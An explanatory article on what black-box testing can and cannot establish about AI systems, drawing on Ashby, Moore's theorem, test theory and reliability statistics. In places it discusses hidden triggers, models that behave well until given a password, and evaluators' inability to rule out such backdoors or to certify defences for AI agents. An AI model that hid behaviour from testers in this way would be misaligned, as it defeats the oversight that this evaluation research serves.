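# Limits of behavioural probing for characterising black-box AI systems

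## What black-box probing is and what it is asked to show

Behavioural probing means choosing a system's inputs and recording its outputs, without examining its internals, to infer what the system does or how it works beyond the cases tried. Someone who types questions into a chatbot and notes the replies is probing it, and so is a company that runs ten thousand scripted conversations before releasing a new version. Someone who can only choose inputs and see outputs has black-box access. Someone with white-box access can inspect or alter the system's internals. In a neural network, these are the weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activations (the numbers the network computes while handling a particular input). Auditors often have a level of access between the two.

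The idea comes from electrical engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described an engineer who is given a sealed box with input and output terminals, may apply any voltage or shock, and must deduce what the box contains. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret bomb-sight failed and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. The name dates from radar work in the Second World War, according to an interview with the historian Peter Galison in Cabinet (2003). Petrick's *Building the Black Box* traces how cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, adopted the concept in the 1950s and 1960s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined the term in the preface he added to *Cybernetics* (1948) in 1961. His black box performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input,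 though we may know nothing about the structure that performs it. He contrasted it with a white box, in which the builder has wired the relation between input and output to a known plan.

### An input-output function, with memory and chance

In the simplest case, a black box is a mathematical function, y = f(x), that maps an input x to an output y. A pocket calculator is close to this. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) writes the relation as y = C[S](x), where S is the system under test and C is the test context, meaning everything around the system that determines which inputs and outputs the tester can reach. The same S in a different context gives a different function.

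Most AI systems need two additions to this picture. One is memory. A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so the output at step t is a function of all the inputs up to that point: y(t) = f(x(1), …, x(t)). Ashby gave a small example of how memory affects testing. A box has two parts, and the observer can see only one of them. The visible part shows a certain behaviour only when the input is at α while the hidden part is in a particular state, and the hidden part enters that state only after the input has been at μ. Sending μ and then α produces the behaviour every time. An observer who tries α without μ before it never sees the behaviour, and neither does one who restarts the box before every input. A trigger is an input condition under which a system shows a behaviour that it does not show otherwise, and in this example the trigger is the sequence μ, α.

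The other addition is chance. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) treats this randomness as one more input, a random seed ω. The agent's new memory is then a fixed function of its old memory, its latest observation and ω, and its action is a fixed function of its memory and ω. An experimenter with a simulator that controls the seed can replay a run exactly, or change one thing and see how the run changes. An outside tester normally cannot control the seed and sees only a spread of outputs, so they can predict only probabilities. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the colour of the next throw but the chance of red is steady at about a half.

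Testing a black box produces a chronological record of inputs and outputs, which Ashby called the protocol. He argued that everything anyone can learn from the box comes from re-coding this protocol, "all that, and nothing more". This holds for a tester who knows nothing about the box beforehand. Ashby also noted that experimenters often have experience with boxes of the same class, and can then choose inputs far better than at random. Many limits of probing that are severe for an unknown box, such as Ashby's example of one that fell from a flying saucer, are much milder when the tester partly knows how the box was built.

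### Four questions

Suppose an online shop worries about one behaviour (X) in its customer service chatbot, which is promising refunds that the shop's policy does not allow. Before launch, a tester sends the chatbot 1,000 prompts, reads the replies and marks each as X or not X. The tester may be trying to answer any of four different questions, which are easy to confuse.

A tester may want to know whether a chatbot ever does a particular thing, such as promising a forbidden refund. One such promise shows that it can, however many good replies follow. If 1,000 prompts produce no such promise, the tester knows only that those prompts did not produce one on that occasion.

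*How often does it do X?* Suppose the tester finds three bad replies in 1,000 prompts, a rate of 0.3%. That rate applies only to the mix of inputs tested. The test distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in testing, and the deployment distribution is how often each kind occurs in use. Suppose half of the prompts were refund demands, because the tester was looking for failures, and all three bad replies were to those demands. The rate among refund demands is then 3 in 500, or 0.6%. If refund demands make up only 2% of what real customers send, and no other messages cause bad replies, the rate in use is about one message in 8,300, against one in 333 during the test. This correction works only for kinds of message that the test included. If customers also paste in photographs of receipts, and the tester never did, the test provides no direct evidence of how the system responds to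 them. Sifakis likewise argues that ten billion simulated miles do not establish that a self-driving car is safe until someone has related them to real miles by road type, traffic and weather.

The claim that a system never does X covers every possible input and every possible history of inputs. Testing can refute such a claim, as Sifakis notes, but a run without failures only gives it some support. He allows exhaustive black-box testing only for memoryless functions on a finite set of inputs, such as simple logic circuits. A chatbot is well outside that class, and without assumptions about the system, no finite set of tests can verify that a behaviour is absent.

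*By what mechanism does it do X?* Even a complete table of every input and its output would not answer this, because many different machines fit the same table. Ashby's example, borrowed from Claude Shannon's work on relay circuits, is a network that must conduct only when two relays are both on. Two contacts in series will do it, and so will indefinitely many other wirings. In the shop's case, the three forbidden refunds might come from a model that misreads the policy, a search tool that fetches last year's policy page, or hidden instructions that put pleasing the customer above everything else. Each fault would need a different repair, even if the replies were word for word the same. Well-chosen inputs can answer some questions about mechanism. Déletang and colleagues compared two agents that were equally successful under ordinary observation, and found by intervening that they steered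 by different cues.

Each of these questions requires more evidence than the one before. One observation is enough to show that a system ever behaves in a certain way. Estimating how often it does so requires a representative sample. Showing that it never does so requires either testing every input or an argument that covers them all. Explaining the mechanism usually requires evidence beyond the inputs and outputs.

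All of this presupposes an oracle, the testers' term for a person or program that can tell X from not X. Sifakis doubts that language models allow a proper one. He argues that rigorous testing of such models "seems almost impossible" because nobody has specified how responses should relate to prompts. That objection is fair for a broad property such as understanding language, or for any property that concerns beliefs and intentions and has no definition in terms of inputs and outputs, but it is too strong for a narrow property. For example, two clerks with the refund policy in front of them would seldom disagree about whether a reply breaks it.

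### Factors, interactions and the number of combinations

To plan a test, an experimenter breaks the input into factors, which are features or settings the experimenter can vary, such as the language of the message, whether it includes an order number, or whether the order is more than 30 days old. The input space is the set of all inputs the system could receive, including context and history.

An interaction is a joint effect of several factors that is not the sum of their separate effects. For two on/off factors, let f(a, b) be the rate of forbidden refunds with the factors set to a and b, where 0 is off and 1 is on. The interaction is

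f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

which is zero when the effects simply add up. Suppose the chatbot never promises a forbidden refund to an English message about an old order, or to a French message about a new one, or to an English message about a new one, but does so in 40% of French messages about old orders. Each factor has no effect when switched on alone. The interaction is 40 percentage points.

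Ordinary software fails in this way too. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a fragment of code in which the faulty line runs only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. It also describes components that run for months without trouble, then start to fail when use of the application suddenly jumps, sometimes because new customers' account records contain a combination of values that had not occurred before. In such cases, the deployment distribution has shifted to include an existing trigger.

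Testing every combination of factors is impractical because there are too many. Thirty on/off factors have 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion, which would take 34 years to test at one per second. The tester's 1,000 prompts would cover about one combination in a million. Each further factor doubles the total, so the 34 switches in a 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, a research centre in Vienna, have 17 billion combinations. Thirty on/off factors are also a very coarse description of a text message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 strings of ten words, before counting any conversation history.

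A tester does not need every combination if the triggers involve few factors, so these totals can mislead. A condition on two on/off factors holds in a quarter of all combinations, so 1,000 random tests will meet it about 250 times. A condition on 20 factors holds in one combination out of 1,048,576, and the same 1,000 tests have roughly one chance in a thousand of meeting it even once. Kuhn and colleagues report how many factors it takes to trigger failures in conventional software. In one NASA application, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. Across the programs studied, no failure needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that if every failure involves at most t factors, testing all combinations of t factors is in a sense as good as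 testing everything. This can take few tests, and the SBA Research tutorial covers all 960 three-switch settings of ten switches with 13 tests.

The argument depends on the "if". The NIST figures describe programs that people wrote, with conditions spelled out in code. A neural network learns its conditions from data, nobody has a list of them, and free text is not divided into factors. A tester who applies the six-factor rule to an AI system is assuming that its triggers are as simple as those in a NASA program, which would need to be tested.

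### The model and the system around it

The shop's chatbot also has several parts. A customer's message may first pass through a filter that looks for abuse. A router chooses which language model answers. A prompt template wraps the message in instructions the customer never sees, perhaps with today's date. A search tool fetches the refund policy, a memory store adds notes from last month's conversation, and a second filter checks the reply before it appears on the screen. Several of these parts are sub-models, which are models inside the larger system, each with its own inputs, outputs and errors. Sifakis (2026) observes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that the protocols now connecting AI agents to tools and to one another provide channels of communication but leave open how to make the interactions reliable.

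Testers therefore need to state what they tested. If the 1,000 prompts went straight to the language model through a developer's interface, the result applies only to the model. The shop's product might do better, because the second filter catches the bad promises, or worse, because the search tool supplies an outdated policy that wasn't part of the test. If the prompts went through the shop's website instead, the result applies to the whole system, with that template, those filters and whatever the memory store held at the time. Replacing the model creates a new system, even if the web page stays the same, and the old result may not apply to it.

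Ashby used a pendulum to show that a system can seem inconsistent when the observer leaves out a variable. If an experimenter records only the pendulum's angle every quarter of a second, 10° may be followed by −24° in one run and by 3° in another, where the pendulum was released from rest at 10°. Recording the velocity as well removes the contradiction. Ashby concluded that a system has to be defined by a list of variables, rather than by pointing at the object. Similarly, if a chatbot answers the same prompt differently on Monday and Tuesday, its answers may vary by chance, or they may depend on a date in the template that the tester didn't list as a variable.

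He added that testing the parts would be enough if the investigator knew each box completely and knew how the boxes were connected, because the behaviour of the whole would then follow. A thousand prompts fall far short of giving complete knowledge of a language model, so good results from separate tests of the model, the filter and the search tool do not show that the chatbot as a whole works well.

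Several kinds of evidence bear on how much probing can reveal about a system. Proofs establish what follows from stated assumptions, and statistical methods turn counts of failures into bounds on failure rates. Computer experiments on functions of known structure check whether a method finds the interactions those functions contain. Researchers have also studied how composed systems fail and run controlled experiments on AI models, some of which had behaviours planted for others to find. Finally, they have observed systems after release, when the inputs come from people who are not testing them.

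## What finite testing can prove and refute

If the shop's chatbot promises a forbidden refund in one test, that proves it can do so, but a thousand good replies do not prove that it can't. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) proves theorems about this asymmetry that hold for any system a tester can observe only from outside. It also shows that there are some requirements that testing can confirm but never refute.

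### Obligations and prohibitions

In this model, a system is the set of behaviours it can exhibit, the simplest being an input paired with an output. One input may have several possible outputs, chosen unpredictably, or none, in which case the system never answers. One system refines another if all its behaviours are also behaviours of the other. This orders systems from the empty system, which does nothing, to chaos, which can return any output to any input. Chaos matters even if nobody builds it, because a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can never rule it out.

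A requirement is the set of systems that satisfy it. An obligation demands some behaviour, so a system that satisfies it will still do so after gaining other behaviours. A prohibition forbids some behaviour, so a system that satisfies it will still do so after losing behaviours. A rule worded as a prohibition can be an obligation. For example, a rule that forbids doing nothing is an obligation, because only the empty system breaks it. Only a trivial requirement, which either every system satisfies or none does, can be both an obligation and a prohibition. If some system satisfies a requirement of both kinds, then so does chaos, the system with every possible behaviour, because adding behaviours can't break an obligation. Every other system then satisfies it too, because each can be made by removing behaviours from chaos, which can't break a prohibition.

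Suppose the shop's chatbot receives only two messages, a refund demand for a new order and one for an old order, and answers only yes or no. It then has four possible behaviours.

| Message | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| New order | must be possible | allowed |
| Old order | must never happen | allowed |

Each subset of these four behaviours is a system, so there are 16 systems. Eight satisfy the obligation to be able to say yes to a new order, and eight satisfy the prohibition on saying yes to an old one.

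### The proofs on a small table

A tester sends the old-order message and the chatbot answers yes. Any system that can give this reply has the forbidden behaviour, so the reply refutes the claim that the chatbot obeys the prohibition, whatever else the chatbot does.

Suppose the tester sends each message a thousand times and gets yes for every new order and no for every old one. Four of the 16 systems could have produced that record. Two of them, including chaos, can also say yes to an old order, so the record does not verify the prohibition. The general proof also relies on chaos, which could have produced any record. If chaos complied with a prohibition, every other system would too, because they all have fewer behaviours, and the prohibition would be trivial. Chaos therefore violates every non-trivial prohibition, so no record can verify one.

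Conversely, finite testing can verify the obligation but not refute it. A single yes to a new order is enough to verify it. Even a thousand noes would not rule it out, because chaos could also have given those answers, and chaos satisfies every obligation that any system satisfies.

*Only* prohibitions are refutable. If a requirement is refutable, every violation of it can be proved by some test record. A system with extra behaviours could produce the same record, so it must violate the requirement too. Adding behaviours therefore never repairs a violation, so removing them never causes one, which is the definition of a prohibition. Similarly, only obligations are verifiable, because a record that proves a system satisfies a requirement also proves that every system with extra behaviours does.

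Many practical requirements combine an obligation with a prohibition. "Give exactly one answer to each message" requires the chatbot to answer and forbids it to give conflicting answers. Testing can catch a chatbot that gives two different answers to the same message, but not one that never answers. For some other requirements, testing cannot expose any violation. Torabi Dashti and Basin give the example of a simplified privacy rule that requires each output to be possible from at least two inputs, so that nobody can work back from the output to the input. A system that can produce any output from any input satisfies this rule and is consistent with every test record. No test record can therefore show that a system breaks the rule, although many systems do.

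### Why the number of inputs does not matter

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, because programs accept far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. The chatbot in the table has only two inputs, but testing still can't verify its prohibition, because the same input might get a different output next time. Torabi Dashti and Basin therefore say instead that testing can show the presence of behaviours but never their absence, "even if an infinite number of tests were allowed". This also corrects a common reading of Dijkstra, because if the bug is a missing feature, testing can show that the bug is absent but not that it is present. Fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash, will hardly ever reveal that the developers forgot to write a feature.

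The theorem treats an output with a probability of one in two and an output with a probability of one in a trillion alike, since the system can produce both. It is therefore a poor guide to language models. A model that draws each word from its full probability distribution gives every word some chance, however small, so it can produce any forbidden sentence. The shop needs to know how likely such a sentence is. Torabi Dashti and Basin leave requirements about probability outside their theory. They note that black-box tests cannot strictly refute a rule that slot machines must pay out 95%, but that testers could devise tests that refute it with a controllable margin of error.

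Testers can observe a system for only a finite time, so they cannot refute a rule that every complaint must eventually get a reply. However long they wait, the reply may still come. If the rule instead requires a reply within 24 hours, one late reply refutes it. Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that, among rules about what may happen in a single run, finite observation can refute exactly the safety properties, which are rules whose every violation becomes certain at some finite point. Other rules concern differences between runs, such as a rule that forbids the chatbot to answer two customers differently when only their names differ, and no single transcript can refute that rule. More generally, for every number k, there is a requirement that k observations cannot refute but k + 1 can.

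### What an assumption adds

Testers often know something about a system before they start, and Torabi Dashti and Basin call testing with such knowledge grey-box testing. They treat an assumption as a set of systems that must include the one being tested. Fewer systems could then have produced a given record, so testers can prove more from the same record.

If the tester knows that the two-message chatbot always answers, and always gives the same answer to the same message, only four of the 16 systems are possible. A single no to a new order then shows that the chatbot never says yes to one, which refutes the obligation. A single no to an old order verifies the prohibition. After one test of each message, only one system remains.

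Exhaustive testing works for a finite, memoryless, deterministic system because neither chance nor history can change its output for a given input. With k possible inputs and q possible outputs, there are q^k such systems, and one test per input identifies which of them is being tested. A logic circuit with 20 on/off inputs has 1,048,576 settings, and trying each of them once verifies or refutes any requirement about its outputs. If the tester skips one setting, the circuit's output there remains unknown, even if the other outputs follow a regular pattern.

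The tester also has to assume that the system always answers. If it may stay silent, a tester who has waited an hour cannot tell whether the answer is still coming or never will.

Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that refuting a requirement under an assumption always amounts to refuting some prohibition. For example, a coffee machine must deliver coffee when someone inserts a coin. If we assume that the machine is deterministic and always delivers something, this obligation becomes a prohibition on delivering anything else, and a cup of tea refutes it. Nobody would assume that a slot machine is deterministic, so a losing spin does not show that it never pays.

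Testing cannot verify the assumption of determinism, which itself prohibits any input from having two different outputs. Testers must either establish determinism another way, such as by analysing the source code, or report it as an untested condition of their results. Establishing it is hard for concurrent software, even with the source code, because the scheduler that decides which operation runs first is often a black box too. A language model on a shared server that processes many customers' requests at once is concurrent in this sense. For systems known to be random, testers sometimes make the weaker assumption that a certain number of repetitions will produce every output the system has for an input. This is reasonable if the outputs are about equally likely, but not if a bad reply occurs once in a million attempts.

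### Machines with memory

Determinism is not enough for finite testing to identify a system that has memory. Edward Moore studied this case in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine, now usually called a finite state machine, has a finite number of internal states, and its current state and latest input together determine its output and next state. The experimenter sees the inputs and outputs but not the states. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite set of experiments on it, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the original.

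Deterministic machine A has one state and answers 0 to every input. Deterministic machine B has n + 1 states in a row. It answers 0 to each of the first n inputs, moving one state along each time, and answers 1 to every input after that. A tester who restarts the machine after every n inputs will never tell A and B apart, even with unlimited tests, because they first differ at input n + 1. Strings of n + 1 symbols would distinguish this version of B from A, but not a version with one more state.

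Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, states that experiments can set a lower bound on a system's number of states, but never an upper bound. If a deterministic box receives the same input 101 times and answers 0 a hundred times and then 1, it must have at least 101 states. If it has only ever answered 0, it may have one state or a billion. As Fields stresses, researchers can still build models of a system and use them to design further experiments. But the theorem means they cannot conclude that a model is complete just because it fits everything observed so far.

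### The cost of identification when the number of states is bounded

A known limit on the number of states makes identification possible. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Automata, experiments with*, an experiment of r − 1 symbols is enough to distinguish any two behaviourally different states of a machine with r states, and no shorter length is always enough. Counted together as one machine, A and B have n + 2 states, so the bound is n + 1, the length at which they first differ. Xie and Dang, in *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components*, report that a tester who knows the inputs and an upper bound on the number of states can recover the box's structure up to equivalence, meaning a machine with the same behaviour but not necessarily the same wiring. They assume, as is usual, that the tester can reset the box.

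Testers often have a design and want to know whether the box conforms to it. Lee and Yannakakis survey methods for checking this in *Conformance Testing*. Suppose the design has n states and p input symbols, no two of its states are equivalent, the box has at most n states, and a reset reliably returns it to the start. The design has pn transitions, one for each state and input. To check a transition, the tester resets the box, follows a known path to the transition's starting state, gives the input, and then applies a short string that helps to identify the state the box has reached. Identifying that state may take up to n − 1 different strings, and the tester repeats the reset, path and input for each one. The path and the string each have fewer than n symbols, so the total length is of the order of pn³, or about ten million symbols for a design with 100 states and ten inputs. Vasilevskii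 proved that some machines require tests of this length, up to a constant factor.

If the box may have k more states than the design, the length of the test grows exponentially with k. Lee and Yannakakis say only that the tests become "inherently longer", but a combination lock illustrates the growth. Suppose the design always outputs 0, while the box outputs 1 after k + 1 particular symbols in a row. The design needs one state and the lock needs k + 1. To exclude every possible lock of this size, the tester must enter all p^(k+1) combinations, where p is the number of input symbols. With ten symbols and three extra states, these are the 10,000 codes of a four-digit PIN. With nine extra states, there are ten billion. The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed and which is standard for designs with a reset, handles extra states in the same way. After each transition, it tries every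 string of up to k further inputs before checking the state, which multiplies the length of the test by roughly p^k.

Resets can also hide faults, as in Ashby's example of a trigger that depends on an earlier input. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* similarly points out that exposing extra states may take a long sequence of inputs, and that each reset splits a sequence into shorter ones. Ten thousand fresh conversations of three messages each could not reveal a behaviour that begins at the fortieth message.

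These are worst cases, and most machines are much easier. Encyclopedia of Mathematics states that no algorithm can identify every machine whose number of states is unknown, but that testers can identify a large share of them. It also states that when a tester has a machine's full description and needs only to find out which of two states it started in, the number of inputs needed for almost all machines grows no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of states. A typical machine with a million states, two input symbols and two output symbols needs at most eight inputs, while the worst machine needs 999,999. "Almost all" treats machines as if they were drawn at random from all possible ones, but a machine built as a lock, or a model trained to behave well until it receives a password, is not chosen that way.

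Every digital computer has a finite number of states, so a bound on that number always exists, but it is useful only if it is small. A language model that reads at most 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470,000 possible inputs. If the model is deterministic and keeps no other memory, testing every input would verify it in principle, but nobody could run that many tests.

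### The same limit for AI defences

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies Moore's kind of argument to defences for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as updating a customer's record. The defences are meant to block any action influenced by someone who lacks the authority for it, such as the author of a document the agent has read. Proposition 5 states that an evaluator who observes a defence in only finitely many interactions cannot establish an unbounded property of it, such as never letting an unauthorised action through. The proof takes two defences that behave identically in every interaction up to the evaluator's limit and differ afterwards. The evaluator sees the same behaviour from both and so must give them the same verdict, although only one is safe. Machines A and B could be the two defences.

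The proposition does not limit refutation, since one unauthorised action shows that a defence has failed. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say an unbounded guarantee requires a declared model of the defence's future code, so the guarantee depends on the real software matching that model. Their tool, SLED, works on declared models with finitely many states. It treats the language model as an adversary that may propose anything the interface permits, and explores every resulting behaviour up to a stated bound.

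Knowledge of the surrounding software can also reduce the work. Xie and Dang consider a program with known code that calls a component with unknown code. Their algorithms use the known code to work out which exchanges with the component could affect a given requirement, and test only those. They give a preliminary estimate that the longest test needed for one common class of requirements is on the order of nm² symbols, where n is the number of states in the program and m is the upper bound on the number of states in the component. In the shop's case, the router and filters could be the known program and the language model the component, but m would be too large for the estimate to be of much use.

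### Mechanism, even with a complete table

Ashby's relay circuits show that many mechanisms can fit the same table. Two well-known arguments extend this point to systems that hold conversations or form mental images.

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. The machine would pass any hour-long conversational test, although it only looks up replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

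An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. If an hour's conversation has 1,000 words, and each word allows only two sensible continuations, the machine would need to store about 10^301 conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that, given such physical limits, passing a demanding enough test would be good evidence of something better than look-up. Block had anticipated the objection. His claim was about what intelligence is, so a logically possible machine is enough. Shieber's argument is more useful for testing real systems. Like a bound on states, it uses a limit on size to exclude machines that behaviour alone cannot exclude. But it excludes only the complete table. A real chatbot could still answer common questions from memorised text and work out the rest, and its size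 would not show which answers were memorised.

John Anderson's *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) dealt with a dispute among psychologists over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as something like sentences. He pointed out that an experiment never tests a form of storage alone, but only together with the processes that use it. Suppose a theory encodes an input x as E(x), transforms the result with T and decodes it with D, so that the output is D(T(E(x))). Let f be any one-to-one translation into another format. A rival theory can use the new format with adjusted processes:

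E′(x) = f(E(x)), T′(z) = f(T(f⁻¹(z))), D′(z) = D(f⁻¹(z)).

Two theories of how a system works can predict the same output for every input if they describe the same calculation in different internal forms, because the translations into and out of those forms cancel. For example, one calculator might multiply two positive numbers directly, while another converts them to logarithms, adds the logarithms and converts the sum back.

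Critics, including Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1979, objected that matching outputs is not enough. A theory of how people think should also predict how long they take, for instance, and constant translation between formats takes time. The two calculators could also differ in their errors, because one that keeps only four digits of each logarithm makes rounding errors that direct multiplication avoids. A tester who records response times and errors can therefore often tell two particular theories apart. Anderson's argument still counts against the claim that no other theory would fit, because a rival can be adjusted to match the times and errors too. He made an exception for decisive physiological evidence, and the nearest equivalent for a neural network is white-box access to its weights and activations.

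## How many tests it takes to bound a rare behaviour

After a thousand good replies from the shop's chatbot, we can put a likely upper limit on how often it promises a forbidden refund, though we cannot prove that it never does. Statisticians call the result of this short calculation the rule of three.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one test ends in failure. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that likelihood drops to 5%:

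(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but if it were above 0.3%, more than 95% of such test runs would turn up at least one failure. Testers who want 99% confidence use 4.6 in place of 3. Failures raise the bound, so if three of the 1,000 prompts produce bad replies, the observed rate is 0.3% and the 95% upper bound is nearly 0.8%.

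A bound of 0.3% is weak for a busy service. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, 1,000 clean tests still allow for up to 30 forbidden refunds a day, and lowering that bound to one a day would take 30,000 clean tests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about 2,500 times a day, and bounding a behaviour at one occurrence a day would take 7.5 billion clean tests.

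The rule also requires independent inputs from the deployment distribution and an oracle that catches every failure. A thousand light rewordings of 20 prompts may provide little more evidence than 20 independent tests. If the oracle misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of tests. With a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and the upper bound on λ is 3/T. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, engineers need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

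Life-critical systems such as aircraft controls can be required to have a failure probability of about one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with that probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so an engineer running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

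Reliability-growth models don't avoid this problem, because the rarest bugs still take too long to find. Developers fix bugs as they find them, so each version of a program should fail less often than the one before. The models fit a curve to this improvement and use it to predict the newest version's failure rate without a fresh round of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth, and the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly along a straight line. At ten inputs per second, the requirement works out at about 2.8 failures per 10^15 inputs, which the line reaches after 23 fixes. Developers have to find the 23rd bug before they can fix it, but by then it causes a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it takes 340,000 years on average. (The match with the rule-of-three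 figure is a coincidence.) For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also depend on the line staying straight across eleven powers of ten with no data.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no preference among the possible failure rates and then sees T hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is T/(T + s). After a year without a failure, the probability of a second such year is therefore only one half. An observer who starts with good grounds for confidence, such as the record of similar systems, can expect a higher probability. But they showed that a feasible amount of testing adds very little to such confidence, so the observer must already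 believe almost everything the tests were meant to establish.

### Why redundant versions do not help

Engineers guard against hardware faults by running three copies of a component and taking the majority output. Some have tried the same with software: separate teams write three versions of a program from one specification, and a voter overrules any version that disagrees with the other two. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, which a few million tests can establish. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together in about 3 × (10^−6)^2 of runs, or three in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is then about one in 100 million, although nobody has tested the system for anywhere near 100 million hours.

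The whole gain comes from assuming independence. Without it, Butler and Finelli put the chance of failure in an hour anywhere between zero and about 1%. Testing each version separately cannot narrow that range, because it doesn't measure how often two versions fail on the same input. That rate has to be as low as the target for the whole system, so measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system. In their example, versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as independence would predict, but a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

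When researchers have been able to measure joint failures, the assumption of independence has fitted the data poorly. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together so much more often than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson could reject independence at the 99% confidence level. This is probably because different programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli note that such experiments only work on fairly unreliable programs, since very reliable ones would produce no joint failures to count. The shop also assumes independence if it multiplies the chatbot's error rate by the rate at which its reply filter misses errors. If the chatbot and the filter use similar language models, they may well fail on the same messages.

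### Where counting is practical

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replied that counting failure-free tests does work for some software. Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, considered programs that respond to separate demands, whose reliability is measured as the chance of failure per demand. Showing with 99% confidence that this chance is at most one in a million takes 4.61 million tests without a failure. The laboratory's test environment checked 320 cases per second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could finish in under eight minutes. In less than four hours, the same machine could try all 2^27 (about 134 million) input combinations of a control algorithm that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags.

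Ashmore also explains why a rough figure is better than none. Safety engineers often enter an implausibly low failure rate for software, such as 10^−31, into their calculations. Suppose a program and a mechanical device back each other up. The device fails at a rate of one in 100, and a separate part of the system fails at a rate of one in 100,000. With a figure like 10^−31 for the program, the separate part looks like the weak point. But if the evidence supports only one in 100 for the program, and the program and device fail independently, they fail together at a rate of one in 10,000, so the engineers should work on them first.

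Ashmore disagrees with Butler and Finelli less than the two titles suggest. His target is a thousand times easier than one in a billion, and he concedes that real-time software and black-box software with unknown internal state are problem cases. For a real-time system, his 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility". Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that normally gets one input a day would need only about 16 months to reach their target if it were tested at ten inputs a second.

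Each message to a chatbot can be a separate test, and testers can run many copies at once, so a few million tests are feasible. Checking the replies is harder. People reading one conversation a minute would need 50,000 hours to read three million. Testers would have to rely on an automatic judge, and the bound would then depend on how many bad replies the judge misses.

### When the trigger is rarer in testing than in use

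All these calculations assume that the test distribution matches the deployment distribution. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses what can happen when they differ. In its setup, an input contains a trigger with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. Each output has a loss, which scores its harm from 0 to 1. L is the difference between the average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. A tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and uses them to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss in deployment.

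Imagine a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on the trigger. Their deployment risks differ by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the m tests contains the trigger, and the tester sees the same kind of record from either model. Any single estimate must then be wrong by amounts that add up to at least δL across the two models, or δL/2 on average. Srivastava's proof goes through a test between two hypotheses, which costs a further factor of two, and concludes that for at least one of the models

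expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

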